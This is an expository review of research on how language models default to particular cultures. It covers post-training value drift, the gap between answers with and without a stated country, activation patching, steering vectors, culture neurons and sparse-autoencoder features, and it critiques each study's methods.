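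Neither comparison can separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot differ in their pretraining text, their example answers, the people who rated their replies and the rules their developers follow, and outsiders can't vary these one at a time. Fenech-Borg and colleagues also asked each question only once, and their methods section doesn't make clear which Chinese model they used. The pattern also isn't consistent across studies. Luther and Brown found both DeepSeek models closer to the United States than to China.

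### Why a base model is hard to compare with an assistant

The obvious test is to compare a model before and after post-training, but the base model may not answer the question. Assistants receive their prompts in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks the user's and the assistant's turns, and most base models have not learned to interpret it.

Researchers can get around this in three ways, each of which can create differences unrelated to culture. They can write the question as an unfinished sentence, as Li and colleagues did, but predicting what a neighbour eats is a different task from giving advice. They can add a cue such as "Response:" and classify the text that follows, but rambling text may be classified as neutral. Or they can offer lettered options and measure the probability the model assigns to each letter.

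The last method is the most common, but it can mislead. Suppose people in country A split 50–50 on a question and people in country B split 80–20. A base model that doesn't connect the answer letters with the options might also give 50–50, matching country A. After fine-tuning, the model makes that connection and gives 80–20, matching country B. It looks as if fine-tuning replaced A's opinion with B's, although B's may already have been in the base model.

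Reading a model's probabilities for each answer, rather than its written responses, rules out text generation as the source of its defaults. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) gave Hofstede's survey to JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for every option without generating text. They placed its default answers on a line from its answers as an American (0) to its answers as a Saudi (1). The defaults scored 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic, but they also lay well off the line, so they were not simply American. They infer that the pattern lies in what the model has learned. JEV's training is not public, so the pattern could come from either pretraining or later training.

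### A shift towards American opinions

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, followed nine open models in the Llama 2 and Mistral families through the stages of training. They used 245 opinion questions that surveys had asked in seven countries, and compared the models' probabilities for the options with the shares of people who chose them. Their measure is agreement with the United States minus agreement with another country, in percentage points:

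| Compared with | Llama 2 base model | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other models moved in the same direction, while agreement with Germany and Australia relative to the United States hardly changed. Every base model agreed more with Nigeria than with the United States, and every finished assistant agreed more with the United States. Pretraining on mostly English text seems unlikely to have produced Nigerian opinions. A base model that doesn't understand the question format could give the same result by spreading its probability across the answer options, so part of the shift may come from learning the format.

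Post-training also made the models' performance less equal across varieties of English. In a game where the model had to guess a secret word from a conversation, its accuracy before post-training differed by about 1 point between American, Indian and Nigerian English. Post-training improved accuracy for all three, but most for American English, and the gap grew to as much as 17.1 points.

### Same base model, different example answers

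A cleaner comparison is to fine-tune the same base model separately on two datasets, since both resulting models can answer questions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this with the base versions of Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion). They used supervised fine-tuning on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, or Alpaca, a set of task instructions with machine-written answers. The English part of WildChat supplied about 256,000 training examples and Alpaca about 47,000.

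The test set has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. The questions come from prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for an earlier dataset. At regular points during training, Bhatia and colleagues had the model answer every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and agreed with 92%. The test measures political and moral stances, which differ between cultures but are not the same as a national default.

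Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) quickly moved the models' stances towards those in the training data. On immigration, training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of giving a neutral answer by 0.38, and nearly all of that change came in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01, but that of a supportive answer by 0.15. The relevant WildChat examples were 72% neutral, and the Alpaca examples were 67% supportive. Most of WildChat's neutral answers were refusals of some kind, which Bhatia and colleagues trace to GPT-3.5. Example answers can therefore pass a default from one company's assistant to another's without anyone choosing it.

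The Llama models come from an American developer and the Qwen models from a Chinese one, and training on the same data shifted both in the same direction. This comparison is better controlled than the one between GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot, but it covers stances on disputed issues and provides little evidence about everyday customs.

### When preference training changes the stance

Developers usually follow SFT with training on pairs of answers. Bhatia and colleagues tried two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with DPO, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and SimPO. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which a separate model scores the answers and a penalty keeps the trained model close to its starting point. SimPO resembles DPO but has no frozen reference copy of the model, and its training signal fades once the chosen answer leads the rejected one by a set margin.

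They report "minimal to no value drift" from these datasets, which is fair for most of the results. But with UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and PPO raised it by 0.20, both more than the 0.15 increase on immigration with Alpaca.

Their explanation for the small changes is that the two answers in a pair usually take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. To test this, they had another model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the data the supporting answer was the chosen one, and in the other version the opposing answer was. The table gives the change in the probability of the chosen stance for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, after SFT on WildChat:

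| Topic | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty | support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

When the preferred and rejected answers differed widely, DPO could override the stance that SFT had set. Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO mostly amplifies stances the model already leans towards and only partly shifts the model against them. This matches the results on immigration but not on abortion, where the probability of opposition rose by 0.90.

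PPO barely changed this model. They attribute this to the penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow larger changes. But after SFT on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54, so the starting model matters too. The Alpaca figures need checking because the published tables list identical changes for the Llama and Qwen models, presumably due to a copying error in one of them.

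Whether preference training changes a cultural default depends on what the answer pairs contain. If both answers about the wrapped present tell the host to open it, and raters choose the friendlier one, their choices give the model no signal to change the custom.

### Can both explanations hold?

Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left pretraining aside, so their finding that SFT sets a model's stances doesn't conflict with the evidence from pretraining text. Pretraining could supply the range of answers a model can give, and post-training could select among them. For the present, this would mean

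P(open it now) = sum over possible hosts of P(host) × P(open it now, given that host)

On this account, pretraining teaches the model what each kind of host does and gives it a first guess about who the host is. Post-training then mostly changes the guess. The invented numbers below assume only two kinds of host, Anglophone and Indonesian, and the Anglophone host opens the present immediately 90% of the time. The last two columns give the overall probability of "open it now" for two models. The first has learned the Indonesian custom and gives an Indonesian host a 20% chance of opening the present immediately. The second has barely learned the custom and puts that chance at 80%.

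| | Weight on the Anglophone host | Custom learned | Custom barely learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 69% | 87% |
| After post-training on Anglophone answers | 90% | 83% | 89% |
| After post-training on Indonesian answers | 10% | 27% | 81% |

Selection works only when there is something to select. In the last column, even a large change in the assumed host barely changes the advice.

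Ryan and colleagues found some evidence that where preference training doesn't cover a topic, a model keeps what it learned in pretraining. They studied Starling, an assistant built on Mistral. On 554 questions such as which country has the best flag, the reward model used to train Starling ranked countries in an order that correlated at 0.93 with a 2017 poll of Americans. Starling itself did not share that ranking. Its preferences, which they estimated from the probability it assigned to each answer, stayed close to those of the other Mistral models, including the base model. This measure may exaggerate the stability, because the probability of a sentence also depends on how common the country's name is, and fine-tuning hardly changes that.

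The DPO results on abortion also fit the selection account, since English text contains many arguments on both sides. But the chosen answers spelled out those arguments, so training could have taught them to the model rather than selected ones it already knew. SFT can also narrow the range of answers, as it did when the Llama 3.1 base model was trained into the Tulu 3 SFT model.

To separate the two contributions properly, researchers would need two kinds of experiment. One would pretrain models on different mixtures of text and then give them identical post-training. The other would train copies of one base model on different, controlled mixtures of opinions. Researchers have run the second kind, which is far cheaper. The first matters most for cultures like those for which Li and colleagues found no memorised foods or garments, because the model may have learned very little about them in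 pretraining that new example answers could bring out.

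## Does a model that falls back on its default lack knowledge of other cultures?

If a model knows the Indonesian custom but still tells an unnamed host to open the present, fine-tuning only has to teach the model when to use that knowledge. Training on several hundred scenarios about presents might then improve its advice on greetings and funerals too, because it already knows those customs. If it never learned them, the same training would teach it only about presents, and it would need separate examples for every other custom.

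GPT-4o matched Jordanian survey answers once the prompt named Jordan, which suggests that it has at least some knowledge of other cultures. But a rough idea that Jordanians are more religious than Finns might be enough to match those answers, and advice about a party in Jakarta takes more detailed knowledge.

### Answers with and without a stated country

When a user asks GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answers "orange". When the question mentions Japan, it answers "green", the usual colour of pumpkins there. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, call this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap.

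They measured it with about 12,000 questions for Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Each question has two options, usually one local and one American. Some ask which name the user is likely to have (Sergey or Bill) or which city they live in (Istanbul or Chicago). Others, which a language model wrote, cover food, drink, traditions and laws, such as the most common alcoholic drink "around here" (rakı or whiskey). The rest come from CulturalBench, an existing test of cultural knowledge, with the country names removed. For Turkey, the gap is

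share of local answers in English, after "I live in Turkey" − share of local answers in Turkish, with no country named

The gap was above 10 points in most of the seven models and tended to be smaller in larger ones. It was 37 points in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 20 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The largest gap, 68 points, was for Bengali in Aya, a model built for multilingual use. Putting a single local word, such as "borscht" or "ruble", before the question closed much of the gap by leading the models to pick the local answer more often.

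The gap depends heavily on the question. In Gemma 2 9B, stating the country raised the share of local answers from 43% to 100% on cities and from 61% to 91% on names, but only from 75% to 86% on CulturalBench. The largest gaps come from questions where the model has to guess who the user is. It isn't obvious that a model should guess this from the language, since many people who write in Russian live outside Russia. Without a stated country, GPT-4o gave no valid answer to 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions, mostly because it declined to guess.

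The low scores without a stated country don't reveal a strong American default either. When Gemma 2 9B got the questions in English with no country named, it chose the American option 60% of the time. In a version with one option from each of the five countries, it chose the American option 22% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. Like the models that Naous and colleagues tested on Arabic sentences, it seems to have had no firm preference and made little use of a weak cue.

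### Where the stated country takes effect

To find out where in the model the country changes the answer, Veselovsky and colleagues used activation patching on Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. Suppose a Russian question offers "1. George" and "2. Sergey" without saying where the user lives, and the model picks 1. The researchers run the model again with "I live in Russia" in front and the options labelled A and B, and this time it picks B. They then copy the activations at the last token from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. The answer depends on the layer:

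- After a copy at an early layer, the model still answers "1". The later layers draw on the original question again and overwrite what the researchers copied.
- After a copy at a late layer, it answers "B", although the question offers no B. By then the activations contain the finished answer, including its label.
- After a copy at a middle layer, it answers "2". The copied activations carry the choice of the Russian name but not yet its label, which the remaining layers take from the original question.

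Changing the labels separates the choice from the finished answer. The probability of "2" jumps at about layer 23 and drops at about layer 30. Copying from a Russian question with no stated country into an English one gave a weaker version of the same pattern. Language therefore seems to affect the answer through the same layers as a stated country, but less strongly.

The researchers also built a steering vector for each country from prompts with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", and added it at a single layer while the model answered questions that named no country. The table gives the share of local answers:

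| Country | No country stated | Its own vector added | Average of the other countries' vectors added | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62% | 78% | 68% | 88% |
| France | 60% | 67% | 64% | 90% |
| Russia | 55% | 74% | 69% | 86% |
| Turkey | 56% | 70% | 68% | 91% |

A country's own vector closed between a quarter (France) and nearly two thirds (Russia) of the gap. These figures are probably a little high, because the researchers picked the layer and strength that worked best for each country.

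Vectors from English prompts also worked on questions in other languages. They transferred less evenly between tasks. A vector built only from questions about names raised the share of local answers from 43% to 67% on questions about cities and from 56% to 64% on the machine-written questions, but only from 75% to 77% on CulturalBench. The evidence that the vectors work across tasks is therefore stronger for guesses about the user than for knowledge of customs.

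In the five-option version, the average of the other countries' vectors raised the share of Russian answers from 29% to 57%, but the share of French answers only from 23% to 29%. Steering the model away from American answers would be enough when the only other option is American, but it would not single out the Russian answer among five. The average may therefore contain a general signal for "use the culture that goes with this language", though it is weak for French.

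Stating the country in the prompt also makes the model's writing less varied. Veselovsky and colleagues collected 30 responses to each of 24 open-ended prompts, such as one asking for a short story about a boy and his kite, and measured how similar the responses were in meaning. In Gemma 2 9B, stating the country raised the average similarity from 0.337 to 0.368. GPT-4o also rated the responses with a stated country as more stereotypical. In the version published in 2026, the researchers call the trade-off between local accuracy and diversity fundamental. Steering kept more of the variety but produced fewer local answers, so it may preserve variety partly because it changes the responses less.

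Some steered responses named things from a neighbouring culture. With the Turkish vector, Gemma 2 9B named the dabke, a dance from the Levant, as the traditional dance and a Syrian dip as the local dish. With the Bangladeshi vector, it named bharatanatyam, a classical dance from southern India. These are single examples, but they suggest the vectors may identify a region more reliably than a country.

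### Recognising a name and producing it

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) compares how well models recognise a local answer in a list with how well they give it unprompted. It tests 18 open models with about 1 to 34 billion parameters. The study takes 27 roles from the *Motif-Index of Folk-Literature*, a catalogue of recurring elements in folk tales, and identifies who fills each role in ten mythologies. The thief of fire, for example, is Prometheus in Greek mythology and Väinämöinen in Finnish. This gives 270 combinations, four of which have no suitable figure.

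They tested the models in three ways:

| Test | What the model is given | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The name and the role | 79% |
| Multiple choice | The mythology, the role and ten names | 67% |
| Free answer | The mythology and the role | 26% |

The probe measures how well the residual stream separates the ten mythologies. The researchers ran each model on sentences of the form "[name] embodies the role of [role]", averaged the activations over the name, and trained a linear classifier to tell which mythology the name came from. They tested it on names it had not seen in training and reported accuracy at the best layer. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, but a classifier that used only the spelling of the names reached 60%. The activations added about 19 points to that on average, and almost nothing in the weakest model.

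In 65% of cases, on average, the probe identified the mythology but the model gave a wrong name. The probe and the model both failed in 18%. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the model represents the cultural difference but loses that information when it turns its activations into words.

The results don't fully support that conclusion, because the probe is run on text that includes the name, while in a free answer the model has to produce the name itself. A model may have learned that Väinämöinen is Finnish without being able to name him when asked who stole fire in Finnish mythology, just as a person may recognise an actor's name but be unable to recall it. The multiple-choice test is closer to a free answer, but it also gives the model the name.

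Some of the questions may also have been confusing. The published list describes one role as the thunder god's weapon but gives Zeus as the Greek answer. The main text describes the same role as the supreme sky god. If the prompts used the list's wording, a model that correctly named Thor's hammer would have been marked wrong. In the multiple-choice test, the ten options would have made the intended answer clear, so confusing wording could explain part of the drop from 67% to 26%.

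As evidence that the loss happens late, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies a model's output matrix to its earlier layers to see which token those layers would produce. The first token of the correct name did not become the top candidate in at least 5% of cases until the last 12% of the layers. Greek and Roman names emerged earlier than the rest, by about 1.3 layers in a 32-layer model. Activation patching, which here copied activations between prompts about different mythologies, also had its largest effect in the last quarter of the network. But by then the activations may already contain the finished answer, as they did in Gemma 2 9B, and copying them would transfer that answer even if the model had made the cultural choice earlier. The test did not include a change of labels, which could have separated the cultural choice from the finished answer.

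The abstract describes models replacing culturally specific names with names from dominant traditions. The clearest example is Roman mythology, where 49% of the wrong multiple-choice answers were the Greek counterpart, compared with about 11% expected if the errors were random. Most other failures don't look like a fallback to a familiar English-language default. Many were refusals, vague replies or another figure from the right mythology. When a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its wrong answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time.

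### How much depends on the language

Better evidence of unused knowledge comes from names that a model gives in one language but not in another. Chelombitko and colleagues asked each question in five English wordings and five in a living language linked to the mythology, such as Italian for Roman gods. English did better by 24 points for Greek mythology and 18 for Egyptian, while the other language did better by 7 points for Chinese and 6 for Finnish. Accepting a correct name from either language raised the share of names recovered by 8 points, or about a third, over the better language alone. A comparison with ten English wordings indicated that the gain came from changing the language, not from the extra attempts.

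These results fit an earlier study of the computations behind such answers, *Language over Content* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers rewrote 50 everyday questions about seven countries as unfinished statements, such as "The most famous football player in the UK is", and gave them to the base version of Gemma 2 2B. To map which features influenced which others on the way to the answer, they used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but break down what part of a layer computes instead of its activations. They scored the overlap between pairs of maps from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

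When the researchers kept the country the same and switched between English, Spanish, Korean and Chinese, the overlap never exceeded 0.03. When they kept the language the same and changed the country, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.60. They conclude that the model stores cultural understanding mainly in paths that depend on the language.

Low overlap between languages is partly unavoidable, because the map includes the steps that process the words themselves, which differ between Korean and English. Some differences between countries are also hard to explain by culture. In Korean, questions about the United States and China overlapped by 0.50, but questions about the United States and Spain overlapped by 0.05. Questions about North and South Korea overlapped by at least 0.44 in the other languages but by 0.10 or less in Korean. Cho and colleagues do not explain the Korean result, and they did not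 intervene on the paths to see which ones affect the answer.

Their result is compatible with steering vectors that work across languages, because a model could process Turkish and English along mostly different paths and still respond to the same "Turkey" direction in both. The result suggests that testing only in English can miss knowledge that a model uses in another language.

### Cultures that overlap inside the model

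Even when a model recognises a culture, its knowledge of that culture may be mixed up with its knowledge of a neighbouring one. *Entangled in Representations* (Yu, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) looks for this with a method called CultureScope, later renamed CulTrace. The model first answers an open question, such as where Greeks like to go on holiday in Greece. The researchers add up its activations for the nouns and verbs in that answer, at one layer, and insert the sum into a separate prompt that asks for a list of cultural items. The model completes the list, and the researchers discard items that have little to do with the question. In the Greek example, the lists from different layers include Rhodes, Crete and Athens, but also Istanbul.

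They did this for 14 cultures in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each item and culture, they compared how often the item appeared with how often it would appear if items were unrelated to cultures:

distinctiveness = (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

Yu and colleagues set an item's distinctiveness for a culture to zero if the item appeared less often than expected. To get the cultural flattening score from Iran to Azerbaijan, they take the items distinctive of both and add up those items' distinctiveness for Iran. In Llama 3.1, this score was high, as was the score from China to South Korea. Assam, Azerbaijan and Ethiopia, for which the method recovered few items, generally had weaker links. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that the model knows too little about these cultures to confuse them much with others.

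The score doesn't separate confusion from real similarity, and neighbouring countries do share customs. Because the score is a sum, a culture with fewer items will also tend to score lower, even if the same share of its items overlaps. Weak links are therefore consistent with a lack of knowledge but don't prove it.

A multiple-choice test gives more direct evidence that some knowledge is missing. Its questions name the country, and the wrong options are correct answers for other countries. For example, a question about a popular family game in China includes yutnori, a Korean board game, and Monopoly as wrong options. When the wrong options came from countries whose languages have different amounts of text, Llama 3.1 chose correctly 43% of the time overall and 39% of the time for the cultures with the least text. For Aya Expanse, the figures were 38% and 31%.

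The models made the expected mistakes only slightly more often than other mistakes. Llama 3.1 chose the answer from a country in the same region 20% of the time, compared with 18% for each of the other wrong options. It chose the answer from a culture with a widely used language 19% of the time, also compared with 18%. Yu and colleagues call the second pattern Western dominance, but their group of cultures with widely used languages includes Algeria, China, Iran and Mexico as well as Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States.

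One result supports the idea that models have knowledge they don't use. Putting the recovered items before the original question raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on open questions from 48% to 55%, while adding a sentence that named the culture didn't help. The activations evidently contained useful information that the first answer had left out. But the items came from activations on that answer, so they may also have prompted the model to reconsider it.

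### Why knowledge can be both unused and missing

The two accounts differ partly because the tests require different amounts of knowledge. Choosing rakı over whiskey for Turkey requires only rough knowledge of which part of the world rakı comes from, whereas rejecting yutnori for China requires telling two neighbouring countries apart. With the country stated, Gemma 2 9B got 86% to 91% of the two-option questions right, while Llama 3.1 got 43% right on the questions with harder wrong answers. The models and the number of options also differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A model with good regional knowledge and poor national knowledge would do well on the first test and badly on the second, and would describe a Levantine dance when steered towards Turkey.

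Whether a model lacks knowledge of a culture also depends on the subject. Encyclopedias and school books cover Greek and Norse gods in detail, but people seldom write down what they do every day. A model could therefore have learned a country's mythology but very little about its table manners. Chelombitko and colleagues, who compare their results with CultureScope, accept that a model can both suppress knowledge at the output and mix up cultures internally.

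For fine-tuning, the most useful measure is how many errors disappear when the prompt states the country. In the Turkish case, Gemma 2 9B gave the local answer 56% of the time without a stated country and 91% with one, so about four fifths of its errors came from knowledge it had but didn't use. Experiments in which blocking a false norm restores the correct answer also suggest that a model can have knowledge its output doesn't show. Training could correct such errors by teaching the model when to give the local answer, but the remaining fifth may need new facts. That share would probably be much larger on questions whose wrong answers are harder to rule out.

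For cultures with little training text, the two accounts lead to opposite advice. Chelombitko and colleagues expect more pretraining on such text to help less than changes at the output, such as looking up facts or fine-tuning on cultural questions. Yu and colleagues recommend giving the model more knowledge. That looks safer for everyday customs, because Li and colleagues found no memorised foods or garments for some rare cultures, and the strongest evidence of unused knowledge comes from countries with widely spoken languages. Even Bengali, the least documented language in the steering experiments, has more than 200 million speakers, so those results may not apply to Assamese, a neighbouring language with far fewer speakers.

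Fine-tuning examples can also supply missing facts, but only the ones they contain. A model trained on a few hundred Assamese answers might learn to answer as if the user lived in Assam, but use Bengali or generally Indian customs where it doesn't know the Assamese ones. Its answers would sound less American, and a test whose wrong options were all American would mark many of them correct.

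## Where in the network is cultural information held, and can it be steered there?

When a prompt states the user's country, Gemma 2 9B selects the local answer in the middle of its 42 layers. That result doesn't show where the model stores the knowledge it uses to do this, so several groups have looked for that knowledge in individual neurons.

A neuron here is a single number that a layer computes to update the residual stream. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Most of the neurons are in the MLP. Each MLP neuron has a fixed vector, and the neuron's value helps set how much of that vector the layer adds to the stream. For example, a neuron that is active in sentences about Japanese food might add a vector that makes the word "miso" more likely.

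To find culture neurons, researchers score every neuron for its link to culture and select those with the highest scores. They then ablate these neurons (set them to zero while the model runs) and check whether the model gets worse at cultural tasks but not at others. As a control, they ablate the same number of random neurons, because removing thousands of neurons could damage the model no matter which ones they are.

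### Upper layers or lower layers?

The two main studies disagree about where the neurons are. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, scored neurons by how unevenly they respond to different cultures. They ran four models on cultural texts for six languages (Chinese, Danish, English, German, Persian and Russian) and recorded how often each neuron was active. They turned each neuron's six rates into shares that add up to 1 and calculated the entropy:

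entropy = −(sum over cultures of share × log of share)

Suppose a neuron is active on 30% of the tokens in the Persian texts and 2% of the tokens in each of the other five groups of texts. Its shares are 0.75 for Persian and 0.05 for each of the rest, which gives an entropy of 0.96. A neuron equally active on all six has the maximum entropy, 1.79. Namazifard and Galke kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

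To separate culture from language, they repeated the procedure on Wikipedia articles and excluded any culture neurons that it also identified in those articles. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained. Most were in the upper layers, close to the output. Ablating a culture's neurons made the model worse at predicting that culture's texts but hardly affected its predictions of other cultures' texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the culture neurons that were not also language neurons accounted for about three quarters of the decline.

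Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, scored neurons by their effect on answers instead:

score = neuron's value × rate at which the correct answer's probability changes with that value

Each neuron's score estimates how much the answer's probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero. The questions came from BLEnD, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge about 16 countries, such as what preschool children in the UK commonly eat as a snack. To remove neurons that matter for other reasons, the researchers subtracted each neuron's score on the same answer options with the question deleted. They also dropped neurons that scored highly on reading exercises where the answer is a country named in the passage, since those neurons may only track country names. In all six models, the remaining neurons made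 up less than 1% of the total and were mostly in the MLPs of the early to middle layers.

Yamamoto and colleagues also tried the entropy method on Gemma-3-12B, a model that both groups studied. The method again selected neurons mainly in the deeper layers, but ablating them barely changed scores on cultural tests. The researchers suggest that these neurons respond to strings of tokens typical of a culture. This would fit other research in which the early layers convert any language into a shared representation, the middle layers process the meaning, and the last layers turn the result back into a particular language.

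The design of the entropy study makes this explanation plausible. Its cultural texts included slang, dialect and irony, while its language neurons were identified using Wikipedia. A neuron that responds to colloquial Persian could therefore be misclassified as a culture neuron. The ablation test measured how well the model predicts text, which depends heavily on producing the right words. Namazifard and Galke also found no neurons shared by all six cultures and concluded that cultural representations are highly specific. But their method would have discarded any neuron that was equally active for every culture, because such a neuron has the highest possible entropy.

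A third study also casts doubt on using entropy to select neurons. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, compared selection methods on models that answer questions about pictures. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ablating the neurons that the entropy method picked for a culture raised accuracy on that culture's questions by 0.6 points, the same as on other cultures' questions. Their own method picks neurons that are much more active for one culture than for any other. Ablating those neurons lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on that culture's questions and by 0.6 points on the others.

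However, the distribution of Zhao and colleagues' neurons across layers varied with the model and the selection method. The researchers also place the neurons in the middle to late layers in their introduction but in the early to middle layers in their results section. The evidence favours Yamamoto and colleagues' neurons for answers to cultural questions, but the location of those neurons in the network is less certain than their effect.

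### Knowledge, etiquette and values

Yamamoto and colleagues measured the effect of ablation on several kinds of test. BLEnD questions on food, work and sport served to find the neurons, and questions on education, family and holidays served to test them. The table gives scores before and after ablation for three of the six models:

| Test | Score from guessing | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
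|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge (BLEnD) | 25 | 64 → 38 | 66 → 36 | 60 → 32 |
| Cultural knowledge (CulturalBench) | 25 | 78 → 62 | 77 → 57 | 71 → 37 |
| Etiquette (NormAd) | 33 | 59 → 52 | 57 → 49 | 48 → 38 |
| Predicting a country's survey answers (WorldValuesBench) | 50 | 64 → 58 | 65 → 61 | 64 → 52 |
| General common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 20 | 80 → 75 | 82 → 75 | 77 → 52 |

Ablating random neurons lowered scores on each of these tests by less than 1 point in Gemma and Qwen, and by 2 to 4 points in Llama. Yamamoto and colleagues summarise the cultural losses as up to 30%, which matches the 30 points that Qwen lost on BLEnD. Llama lost even more on CulturalBench, but it also lost 25 points on common sense, so the neurons removed from Llama were not specific to culture.

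Scores for etiquette and values fell less than scores for knowledge. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because guessing alone gets 50 on the survey test. Gemma lost 67% of its lead over guessing on BLEnD, 26% on etiquette and 39% on the survey. The survey score rose slightly in two of the other models, Phi-4 and Falcon3-10B.

The researchers found a similar contrast when they looked for neurons specific to one country. Ablating the Mexico-specific neurons hurt knowledge of Mexico most and knowledge of Spain second most, but the effects on etiquette showed no clear pattern. They conclude that country-specific neurons capture less about etiquette and values. The separation is incomplete, however, because ablating neurons found with etiquette questions lowered scores on all the cultural tests.

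These neurons also look more like pieces of knowledge than like a switch that makes the model consider culture. The highest-scoring neuron in Gemma-3-12B contributed to the correct answer on only 29% of cultural questions, whereas such a switch should help with almost all of them. The top Iranian neuron scored highly on questions about Iran and Azerbaijan, two cultures that Yu and colleagues found to overlap in Llama 3.1.

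Every BLEnD question names a country, so the questions test a model's cultural knowledge and steerability rather than its default. Removing the neurons could make a model unable to answer correctly what British children eat, without changing which country its answers reflect when the prompt names none.

Training unrelated to culture can also weaken a model's cultural knowledge. Yamamoto and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B on two general language tasks: judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and judging whether two sentences mean the same. Each run updated about 10% of the weights, either in the parts of the model with the most culture neurons or in parts with none. The model improved at the tasks either way, but its scores on cultural tests fell when training updated the parts with the most culture neurons and hardly changed otherwise.

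This is a reason for developers who want to teach a model an unrelated skill to leave the parts rich in culture neurons alone. It is weaker evidence that culture neurons are special, because the parts rich in them were all MLPs in the early to middle layers, while the other parts were mainly at the two ends of the network. Updating those MLPs may damage factual knowledge of every kind, not just cultural knowledge.

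### From neurons to features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, therefore used the features of sparse autoencoders, which tend to have one recognisable meaning each. They collected 4,334 statements about 22 countries, about half from an existing dataset and half written by GPT-4.1. For each feature, they recorded its highest activation in each statement and calculated its mutual information with the country:

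mutual information = sum over activation levels a and countries c of P(a, c) × log [P(a, c) / (P(a) × P(c))]

The score measures how much a feature's activation reveals about the country. A feature equally active for all 22 countries scores zero. The researchers ranked the features by score and kept the highest-ranked ones that together made up a set fraction of the total. They then averaged the activations of these features over each country's statements to get a profile of that country, which they call a Cultural Embedding.

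As a side effect, the ranking tends to favour features that a region shares. If all 22 countries had equally many statements, a feature active for exactly one country would carry 0.27 bits of information, while a feature active for exactly four would carry 0.68 bits, because it splits the list more evenly. Khanuja and colleagues found many regional features, including one for olives and olive oil shared by Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. Steering towards Japan also made the output more similar to the profiles of China and South Korea.

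In Gemma-2-9B, the features in the first 16 layers mostly responded to identifying words such as "Indian", while those in the last nine responded to topics such as Indian cuisine, Japanese government or sanctions on Russia. These descriptions come from automatic labels, so they are approximate. Probes at every layer could identify the country from statements with the country names removed. Their macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives each country equal weight, was above 30% in all layers and higher in later ones, compared with 4.5% by chance.

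This is compatible with the neuron study's finding that most cultural knowledge is in the early to middle layers, because the features describe the running total in the residual stream, while the neurons are part of what a single layer adds to it. A middle layer could supply the fact that Greeks produce olive oil, and a feature at layer 38 could still detect it.

### The default in feature space, and steering away from it

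Khanuja and colleagues also used the profiles to measure defaults. They had Gemma-2-9B respond to creative writing prompts that named no country, and compared the features of each response with the 22 profiles. The United States was the closest match for 33.1% of the responses and the United Kingdom for 26.9%.

The method assigns every response to a country, even a story with no cultural detail. The list also has seven English-speaking entries (England and Scotland appear separately from the United Kingdom) but no South American country and only one African one, Egypt. The exact percentages therefore depend on which countries are listed. The imbalance can't explain the whole result, though, because an even split across the list would give the seven entries only 32% of responses.

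To steer the model towards a country, the researchers subtracted the average profile of the other countries from that country's profile. They converted the difference into a steering vector and added it while the model generated text.

Two language models then compared the steered responses with unsteered responses to prompts that included "I am from [country]". They judged which response reflected the culture better (faithfulness) and which mentioned less common things (rarity), and disagreements counted as ties. In Gemma-2-9B, steering without the sentence won 48% of the comparisons on faithfulness and lost 24%. On rarity, it won 53% and lost 17%. Combining steering with the sentence raised the win rates to 55% on faithfulness and 59% on rarity.

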